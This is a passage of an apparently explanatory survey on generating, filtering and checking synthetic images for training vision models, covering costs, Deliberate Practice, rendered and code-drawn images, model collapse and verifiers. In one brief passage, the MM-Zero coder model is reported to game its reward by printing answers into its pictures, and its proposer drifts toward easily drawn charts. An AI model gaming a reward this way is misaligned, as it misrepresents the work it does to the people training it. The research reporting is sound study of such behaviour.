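| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 0.12 cents | 0.86 cents | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | 0.23 cents | 1.73 cents | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | 0.47 cents | 3.45 cents | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | 0.62 cents | 4.60 cents | December 2026 |

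Checking an image with Carbon as judge costs more than generating it with Nano Banana 2.1 once the verdict exceeds about 1,400 output tokens. With Hydrogen as judge, the threshold is about 4,200 tokens. For an open generator at 0.13 cents an image, even a bare verdict from Hydrogen costs more than the image. Human review costs still more, at 5.6 cents per image, assuming a wage of $20 an hour and ten seconds per image, the pace of the reviewer in the insulator study.

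These prices change quickly. Google halved the price of its images in October, while Carbon's price doubled on 1 December when a promotion ended. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027. Google also offers Gemini 4 models at half price for batch jobs, which suits filtering that doesn't need immediate results. According to TrustList, OpenAI does not offer batch processing for Sunburst.

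For a dataset like VisionFoundry's, one attempt costs 5.59 cents if Nano Banana 2.1 makes the image, Hydrogen checks it after reasoning, and the prompt costs half a cent (assumed). At VisionFoundry's success rate, a usable image then costs 7.9 cents. Auditing 1,000 images at an assumed 30 seconds each and $30 an hour adds $250, which brings 10,000 usable images to about $1,040, or 10.4 cents each. For 1,000 usable images, the same audit would add 25 cents per image, about three times the cost of making and checking it. Small datasets therefore need a smaller audit, which leaves more uncertainty about their labels.

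### One budget, three ways to spend it

Money spent on a filter or a slower generator cannot buy more images. The example below spends $100 on pictures for a fixed list of short prompts, so the prompts cost almost nothing. Every input except the prices of the two checks rests on assumptions:

- The slower generator costs 0.13 cents per image, as in the price table, and the few-step generator costs a tenth of that.
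- The few-step generator gets 20% of images wrong. The slower one gets 30% wrong, because it runs with weak guidance for the sake of variety.
- A quick check (Gemini 3.8 Flash, bare verdict) keeps 40% of wrong images and discards 5% of correct ones.
- A strict check (Hydrogen, after reasoning) keeps 3% of wrong images and discards 30% of correct ones.
- The few-step generator can draw 3,000 clearly different correct pictures for these prompts, and the slower one 30,000. The strict check never accepts half of them, the unusual ones.

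If all $M$ possible pictures are equally likely, $n$ correct images contain about $M(1-e^{-n/M})$ different ones.

| | Few-step generator, quick check | Slower generator, quick check | Slower generator, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 0.133 cents | 0.25 cents | 1.86 cents |
| Images generated | 75,200 | 40,000 | 5,400 |
| Images kept | 63,200 | 31,400 | 2,700 |
| Wrong images among those kept | 9.5% | 15.3% | 1.8% |
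| Different correct pictures | 3,000 | 17,600 | 2,400 |

The few-step generator gives the most images, the strict check gives the cleanest labels, and the slower generator with a quick check gives the most variety. The few-step generator produces 95% of its distinct images with about the first $16, and almost all the images from the remaining $84 are repeats.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the few-step generator can draw only 3,000 different pictures. If it could draw 30,000, like the slower generator, it would produce about 25,500 of them and do better than the slower one in every row. The true number could be higher than 3,000 if the prompts already vary the scene. Generating a few hundred images and counting near-copies would cost under a dollar and could be enough to choose between the two generators.

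With the strict check, the choice of generator also has little effect on price, since an attempt costs 1.86 cents with the slower generator and 1.74 cents with the few-step one. Anyone who pays for careful checking may as well use the slower generator, which gives more varied images.

The table can't show which dataset would train the best model. A classifier trained from scratch on images generated from short prompts probably needs variety most, while an assistant learning to tell which of two objects is nearer may need clean labels more.

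### Equal numbers, unequal money

Published experiments rarely compare methods at the same cost. Zhou and colleagues found filtered images better than unfiltered ones, but compared sets of 1,000 images each. At the prices above, the filtered set would cost about $78 and the unfiltered one about $39, so $78 would buy about 2,000 unfiltered images. Roughly 1,600 of those would be correct if the audited error rate applied. Nobody has tested whether 1,000 filtered images would still be better than these 2,000 unfiltered ones.

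The comparison of Google's generator with the open Qwen-Image-2512 has the same gap. If the open model costs a tenth as much to run, the same money could produce about ten times as many images.

Liu and colleagues' selected million images did better than a random million from the same pool, but three million random images did slightly better than the selected million. The pool already existed, so using more of it required no further generation. Selection can still save money on training, a cost the formula leaves out, and that saving may matter more to someone who trains many models on one dataset.

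A fair test would give each method the same total budget for prompts, images, checks and training, and let the number of images vary. Researchers could also report the cost of reaching a given accuracy.

### Generating only what the model still gets wrong

Most generated images teach a partly trained model little, because it already classifies them correctly. The obvious remedy is to generate a large pool and keep only the hard images, but this pays for all the easy ones too. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, steer the generator towards hard images instead. Their method, Deliberate Practice, trains a classifier as follows:

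1. It generates an initial set of images with an ordinary sampler, and the classifier starts training on them.
2. At regular intervals, it measures the classifier's accuracy on real validation images.
3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, it generates a new batch of images that the classifier finds hard.
4. It adds them to the training set and continues, repeating steps 2 and 3 until a final phase with a falling learning rate.

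Hard here means uncertain. If the classifier gives image $x$ the probability $f(y\mid x)$ of belonging to class $y$, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(x)=-\sum_y f(y\mid x)\log f(y\mid x).$$

A classifier's entropy $H$ is near 0 when it assigns almost all the probability to one class, and $\log 2\approx0.69$ when it splits the probability equally between two. At each denoising step, the sampler estimates the finished image, computes $H$ for that estimate and nudges the image in the direction that raises $H$. A setting $\omega$ controls the size of the nudge.

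The kind of image that is hard for the classifier changes during training. For "school bus", the early hard images had odd colours or were grey, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Images that the classifier got wrong when they joined the training set would often have been easier for it earlier in training. A single round of filtering before training would therefore pick some of the wrong images.

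On ImageNet-100, 400,000 images generated this way matched the accuracy of 3 million ordinary ones. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 gave higher accuracy than 13 million. A guided image takes 1.82 times as long to generate on an Nvidia H100, so even guiding all 640,000 would have taken less than a tenth of the time needed to generate the 13 million.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also compared guidance directly with filtering. Both methods started with 130,000 ordinary images and added 130,000 hard ones, which filtering chose from pools of up to 2.4 million. Guidance needed about a fifth of the computing time for a similar gain in accuracy, which implies that filtering generated about nine images for each one it kept. By the same arithmetic, guidance takes less computing time only when a filter would discard more than 45% of its pool.

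In both versions, favoring uncertain images too strongly lowered accuracy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suggest that the hardest images include harmful outliers. An image that doesn't show its class would also confuse the classifier, and the method has no verifier to remove it.

Even after longer training with 9.1 million generated images, the classifier reached only 55.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for training on 1.3 million photographs. An earlier run by Fan and colleagues had reached 54% with 64 million generated images, so the method achieved similar accuracy with about a seventh as many. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings and artistic renditions, it scored higher than training on real data, with 36.0% against 32.5%.

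Step 2 of the method also needs real labelled images, 50,000 for ImageNet, which could be used for training directly. The classifier reached 55.7% accuracy on the 1.3 million real training images, which were not used to train it, so it had not simply adapted to the validation set.

Steering requires access to the generator's internal steps, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only finished pictures. A developer using a closed generator can still direct spending through the prompts, for example by making 100 examples for each skill, testing the assistant, and spending the rest of the budget on the skills where it still fails. For assistants, this may save less than expected. Qwen gained about as much on CV-Bench-3D from VisionFoundry's colour questions as from its depth questions, and aiming images at a model's failures added at most a point in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

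### Images with known contents

A large part of the cost comes from not knowing what the generator drew. Software that builds an image from an explicit description avoids this problem. If a 3D scene contains a dumpster two metres from the camera and a candle five metres away, a program can work out which is nearer without a verifier, though it still has to check that both objects are visible.

*BlendFusion* (April 2026) renders pictures from 3D scenes with path tracing, which simulates how light travels. It places eight cameras in a ring around each object, at eye level and at a distance where the object fills two thirds of the picture's height. Many of these views are useless because a wall blocks the object or the light is poor. Simple brightness and visibility rules remove the worst views, and a vision-language model then rejects pictures that would be hard to describe.

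| Scene | Pictures rendered | Passed the simple rules | Passed both filters | Renders per picture kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Square | 8,240 | 62.0% | 53.4% | 1.9 |
| Bistro Exterior | 10,368 | 45.0% | 31.9% | 3.1 |
| Barbershop | 15,976 | 16.1% | 5.2% | 19.3 |
| All eight scenes | 51,264 | 33.8% | 21.9% | 4.6 |

This pipeline rejects more pictures than Fine-T2I's image filters, but most failures take little compute to detect. Simple rules remove two thirds of the pictures before the vision-language model has to check them. Better camera placement also saves money. In the barbershop, cameras placed at random gave usable pictures 1.3% of the time.

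Rendering guarantees correct geometry but not correct captions. The vision-language model that filters the images also writes the captions from what it sees, so it can miscount or confuse left and right. The software could have written them from the scene file instead. Rendering also reduces variety and realism. All the images come from eight scenes, at only 256 by 256 pixels, and they look less like photographs than generated images often do. The final dataset has 7,500 images, and no one has yet reported training a model on it.

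Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Zero*, get their pictures from code. Three copies of one vision-language model work together:

1. The proposer writes a description of a picture, an easy question with its answer, and a hard question without one.
2. The coder turns the description into SVG code, a text format for drawings, and a program renders it.
3. The solver answers the easy question several times. If its answers match the proposer's, the drawing probably shows what the description says.
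4. The solver also answers the hard question several times, and its most common answer becomes the training label.

The three copies learn one at a time through reinforcement learning, while the other two stay fixed. The training uses no outside images or labels. After three rounds, the average score on ten tests rose from 50.7% to 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 50.9% to 56.0% for MiMo-VL-7B. Most of MiMo's gain came from HallusionBench and two other tests, where it had started low.

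Code that draws three bars at heights 10, 20 and 30 produces exactly those bars, so a program could compute any answer from the numbers. MM-Zero instead takes the majority vote among the solver's answers as the label, and it trains only on hard questions where between 27% and 75% of those answers agree. If agreement is a fair guide to correctness, at least a quarter of those labels are wrong. Training still helped, which suggests that the model can learn from quite noisy labels.

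Failed drawings are common but cheap. About 70% of the code from the larger models produced a picture, or 1.4 attempts per picture, compared with 40%, or 2.5 attempts, for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. A failed attempt uses some text tokens, and a program detects it immediately. Assuming 2,000 tokens, the code would cost 1.5 cents at Hydrogen's December price.

Code can draw charts, diagrams, tables and geometry well, but it draws furry dogs and cluttered kitchens badly. The range of pictures can also shrink during training. Without a reward for varied content, the proposer drifted towards histograms and other easily drawn pictures. Qwen's average score rose from 50.3% to 51.7% in the first round, then fell to 49.4% by the third. When Li and colleagues instead removed a limit on the reward for solvable pictures, the coder increasingly printed the answers in the pictures.

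## Repeated training on generated images

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a model trained on images from a finished generator, and nothing that model produced went back into training. In practice, generators and VLMs already supply each other with training data. Meituan used Qwen2.5-VL to help caption the training images for its LongCat-Image generator, according to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model from the same family on generated images. Ma and colleagues built Fine-T2I so that generators could train on other generators' images. Generated images that people post online may also end up in later web crawls.

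Model collapse is a decline in quality or variety when generative models are trained on generated data round after round, but researchers use the term loosely. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) applies it whenever a model trained on generated data does worse than the generator that produced the data, which can happen in a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it when the error is higher after many rounds than at the start.

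### How variety shrinks in a small example

Suppose a single number describes each image, such as camera height, and the numbers for real images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator learns the mean and variance of its training data and draws new numbers from a normal distribution with those values. In each round, a filter keeps only the numbers within two standard deviations of the mean, and the next generator trains on those.

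Cutting a normal distribution at $a$ standard deviations on either side leaves a fraction

$$c=1-\frac{2a\,\varphi(a)}{2\Phi(a)-1}$$

of its variance, where $\varphi$ is the density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For $a=2$ this gives $1-0.216/0.954=0.77$. The filter removes under 5% of the samples but 23% of the variance, because the discarded samples lie farthest from the mean. After three rounds the variance is $0.77^3=0.46$. Values more than two original standard deviations from the mean made up one in 22 of the real images, and the generator now produces them about once in 300.

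If half of each round's data is fresh and real, the variance changes according to

$$v_{t+1}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,c\,v_t,$$

and settles near $0.5/(1-0.39)=0.82$. The table also shows what happens if each generator trains on the original real batch plus an equal batch from every round so far.

| Training data for each new generator | Variance after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
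| Only the previous generator's filtered samples | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Half filtered samples, half fresh real data | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Original real data plus all filtered samples so far | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Fresh data stops the decline in variance at a level that depends on how much of the data is fresh. When a tenth is fresh, the variance settles at 0.33. Accumulating old data only slows the decline, because the real batch becomes a smaller share of the total each round.

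The example leaves out several things that matter for images. It assumes unlimited samples, so the generator's estimates contain no random error and an old batch of real data is as good as a new one. Its filter removes samples equally from both sides, so the mean doesn't change, whereas a filter that keeps more side views of trucks would also shift the mean. Real images form many clusters, and a whole cluster can disappear. The example also has no captions, which can be wrong, and no texture errors, which the next generator can copy.

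### The first image experiments, 2023–2024

Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) named the problem in image generators Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarises the three loops they compared. In the first, each new generator trained only on its predecessor's images. The second kept a fixed set of real images in every round, and the third added new real images every round. They concluded that any loop without fresh real data eventually collapses, so a fixed set only delays the decline. The same summary describes a diffusion model whose precision rose while its recall fell sharply when it was trained on mixtures of real and generated images.

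Shumailov and colleagues (2024) popularized the term "model collapse". According to *Technohybridism* (2026), they found that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear, as in the first row of the table. Boháček and Farid (2023) also trained Stable Diffusion repeatedly on generated images. According to *Model Collapse* (2026), they started from a half-corrupted dataset and repeatedly generated new training images from the prompt "older hispanic man".

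### A generator and a vision-language model in one loop

These early loops each involved one generator. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran loops with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (their tables list version 1.4) and BLIP-2, a VLM that writes captions. They started from 1,000 captioned COCO photographs and fine-tuned all of each model's weights for ten rounds, in three arrangements:

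- **Alone.** Stable Diffusion drew new images for the same captions each round and trained on them. BLIP-2 wrote new captions for the same photographs and trained on those.
- **With a frozen partner.** Before each training step, the other model relabelled the data without learning anything itself. A frozen BLIP-2 wrote new captions for Stable Diffusion's images, and a frozen Stable Diffusion drew new images for BLIP-2's captions.
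- **Together.** Both models trained on the generated pairs and relabelled data for each other.

They evaluated images with FID, which measures their distance from real images, and captions with BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones.

| Training data over ten rounds | FID of images (lower is better) | BLEU-4 of captions (higher is better) |
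|---|---|---|
| The model's own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Output of the original model every time | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Own output, relabelled by a frozen partner | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Own output mixed with that of another frozen model | 194.2 (FLUX.1) | 0.071 (MiniCPM) |
| Both models training together | 312.5 | 0.009 |

When Stable Diffusion trained repeatedly on generated images, its output lost variety in CLIP's feature space four times as fast as when it trained on real photographs. Colours became more saturated and background detail vanished. CLIPScore still rose because the captions didn't mention the lost details, so a CLIPScore filter would probably miss this kind of decline. The generator also drew women more often when asked for people in various occupations, even in occupations where it already drew mostly women. Lowering the saturation after each round moved the gender balance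 back towards its starting point for most occupations, which supports Hu and colleagues' guess that the generator associates saturated colours with women.

BLIP-2's captions became more varied, unlike in the normal-distribution example. By the tenth round, the model used about 200 more distinct tokens than after fine-tuning on human captions, but its grammar had deteriorated. CLIPScore peaked in the third round and then fell. Measuring variety alone would therefore not have revealed the decline in quality.

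The second row of the table shows how much of this damage comes from repetition. Stable Diffusion reached an FID of 242.1 even when it trained only on images from its original version, so training on its own latest output added only 11 points. Ten rounds of full fine-tuning on 1,000 images would probably harm any large generator. Repetition also cut the BLEU-4 score for captions by more than half, but all the scores are very low, partly because BLIP-2 naturally writes longer captions than those in COCO.

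Relabelling with a frozen partner clearly improved the images (223.1 ± 8.2 against 253.2 ± 5.4). The captions also seemed to improve, although the error ranges overlap. The caption result is the most interesting for this topic because BLIP-2 trained on generated images only when Stable Diffusion relabelled its data. A generated image that fits a caption may be better training data than a photograph that no longer does. When both models trained together, neither provided a fixed reference, and each apparently learned the other's errors.

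Images after ten rounds also kept improving as the number of denoising steps increased, although FID in a single round was best at 50 steps. Adding a tag such as "Synthetic image of" to each caption lowered FID to 244.5. A meaningless "#" lowered it to 245.2, so the tag's meaning probably did not matter.

### Keeping real data in every round

The simplest remedy is to keep real images in the training data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) finds, in both theory and experiments, that models can be trained repeatedly on generated data without collapsing as long as every round includes real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises theoretical work that also requires the share of real data to stay above a negligible level.

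Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reported that models avoid collapse if generated data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. This seems to conflict with the last row of the normal example, where variety keeps falling. The type of error probably explains the difference. According to Yi and colleagues, analyses of this kind treat each round's error as random noise, which larger datasets can average out. A filter that always cuts the same tails causes a systematic error, which averaging can't remove.

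Training on generated images can avoid collapse without improving the model. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) repeatedly retrained a chest X-ray generator on its own output, and the images became less like authentic X-rays. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones did not reliably improve diagnostic classifiers.

### When verification is enough

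Someone without fresh real data can instead discard bad samples. Feng and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited data. Let $p$ be the share of wrong labels before filtering. In terms of the verifier's false accept and false reject rates, the classifier learns perfectly if $p$ is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{FA}{1-FR}},$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above it. The threshold is the point at which half of the *kept* labels are wrong. Without a verifier it is 50%, and with a perfect one it is 100%. VisionFoundry's audited error rates give about 97%, far above its generator's error rate of 22%.

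However, that margin is of little use for predicting collapse, because the theorem assumes that a model generates only the labels and that the inputs come from the real distribution. When the images are also generated, correct labels don't guarantee that the images are varied.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic and news summaries, not on images. They trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, then trained new ones on its answers. Training on ten million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a worse model than the first. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the original at a threshold of about 0.65, equivalent to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and slightly over half of the wrong ones.

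Yi and colleagues examined many rounds instead of one. In their linear model, the data follow a true parameter $\theta^\star$, and the verifier accepts samples that lie close enough to its own idea of that parameter, $\theta_c$. After $k$ rounds the model's estimate $\theta_k$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\;\le\;\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb E\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

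The first term shrinks towards zero, and so does the noise if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The model therefore converges to the verifier's belief $\theta_c$ and gradually forgets the original data. In the long run, it improves only if $\theta_c$ is closer to the truth than the model was at the start. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

Yi and colleagues trained a VAE on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on digits it had generated. A verifier kept the most realistic 10% of images for each digit, because without a quota per digit the easiest digits would have dominated the set. FID reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a VAE trained on all 60,000 real images, while retraining without a verifier led to severe degradation. But the strongest verifier had itself been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the retraining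 mostly passed on information from those images. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

The number of samples used in each round also matters. In language-model experiments in *Spend Wisely* (2025), filtering with a reward model raised performance at first. Performance later fell when every round used the same amount of data, but it improved more steadily when the amount increased each round.

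In the normal-distribution example, verification slows the loss of variance but does not reverse it. The filter there accepted or rejected each sample based on the current generator's spread. A verifier based on the real distribution that accepted everything between −2 and 2 would leave a variance of 0.43 after ten rounds instead of 0.08.

### Verifiers from the same model family

A verifier from the generator's own family can meet Feng and colleagues' condition for a single round. In VisionFoundry's audit, Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 30 of the 31 wrong images that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made. But a verifier's general ability and how closely it is related to the generator don't alone determine whether it meets the condition. In the summary task, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using Llama-3 to choose among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Training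 on the summaries that Llama-2 itself chose produced a better model than the original.

Feng and colleagues explain that Llama-2 was choosing from more news articles than it had trained on, so the articles added information. The eigenvalue task provided no extra information. Among the transformer's 50 best candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time. But the answer it rated most likely was correct only 19.2% of the time, compared with 20.2% for its first attempt without any search.

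The condition for many rounds is harder to meet, because the verifier must have correct information that the generator lacks. Two models that learned from similar data probably share many errors. If both mistake a boat's stern for its bow, each round will confirm the error. The VisionFoundry variant in which Qwen2.5-VL filtered its own training images doesn't test this, because it ran for one round and took its answers from the prompts. MM-Zero comes closer, because it trains copies of one VLM on each other's output. Qwen's early gain in MM-Zero disappeared without a reward for variety.

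### Generated images in web-scale datasets

Developers of image generators now treat generated pictures in web data as contamination. Meituan's team found that even a small share gave LongCat-Image's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture and made training settle early on a narrow solution that limited realism later. They removed every image that a detector flagged as AI-generated from the first two training stages, hand-picked the synthetic images used for fine-tuning, and then used the detector as a reward model to steer the generator away from an artificial look. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent's developers also dropped every image from sources with a high proportion of AI content. Their filters cut over 10 billion raw images to nearly 5 billion, but they also removed duplicates, watermarked pictures and collages, so the reduction isn't an estimate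 of the generated share. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists several other generators whose developers use AI-image detectors, including Z-Image.

Measurements of AI-generated content on the web mostly cover text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites one sample in which nearly half of English-language pages were primarily AI-generated, and a study that found AI involvement in about 35% of new English-language pages by mid-2025. Pew Research Center excluded images from its measurement.

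Generated images are hard to count because detectors fall behind the generators. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six detection systems on 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025 and a similar number of authentic ones. The share of generated images the systems caught fell over those years, while false alarms stayed about level. If 20% of a crawl is generated, and a detector catches 60% of those images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, it flags 16% of the crawl. A researcher who corrects that figure using an old catch rate of 90% would estimate that 13% of the crawl is generated. The missed images also end up in the "real" part of the next training set, and keeping real data as a remedy depends on that part containing no generated images.

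A limited search found no 2026 count of generated images in a web-scale dataset and no measurement of their effect on VLMs, though such work may exist. The closest evidence is an older experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which mixing generated images with photographs left CLIP's average accuracy almost unchanged in the largest run. Every caption in that experiment still had its photograph, and all the generated images came from Stable Diffusion. In a web crawl, generated images come from many generators, and the text with them often has no matching photograph.
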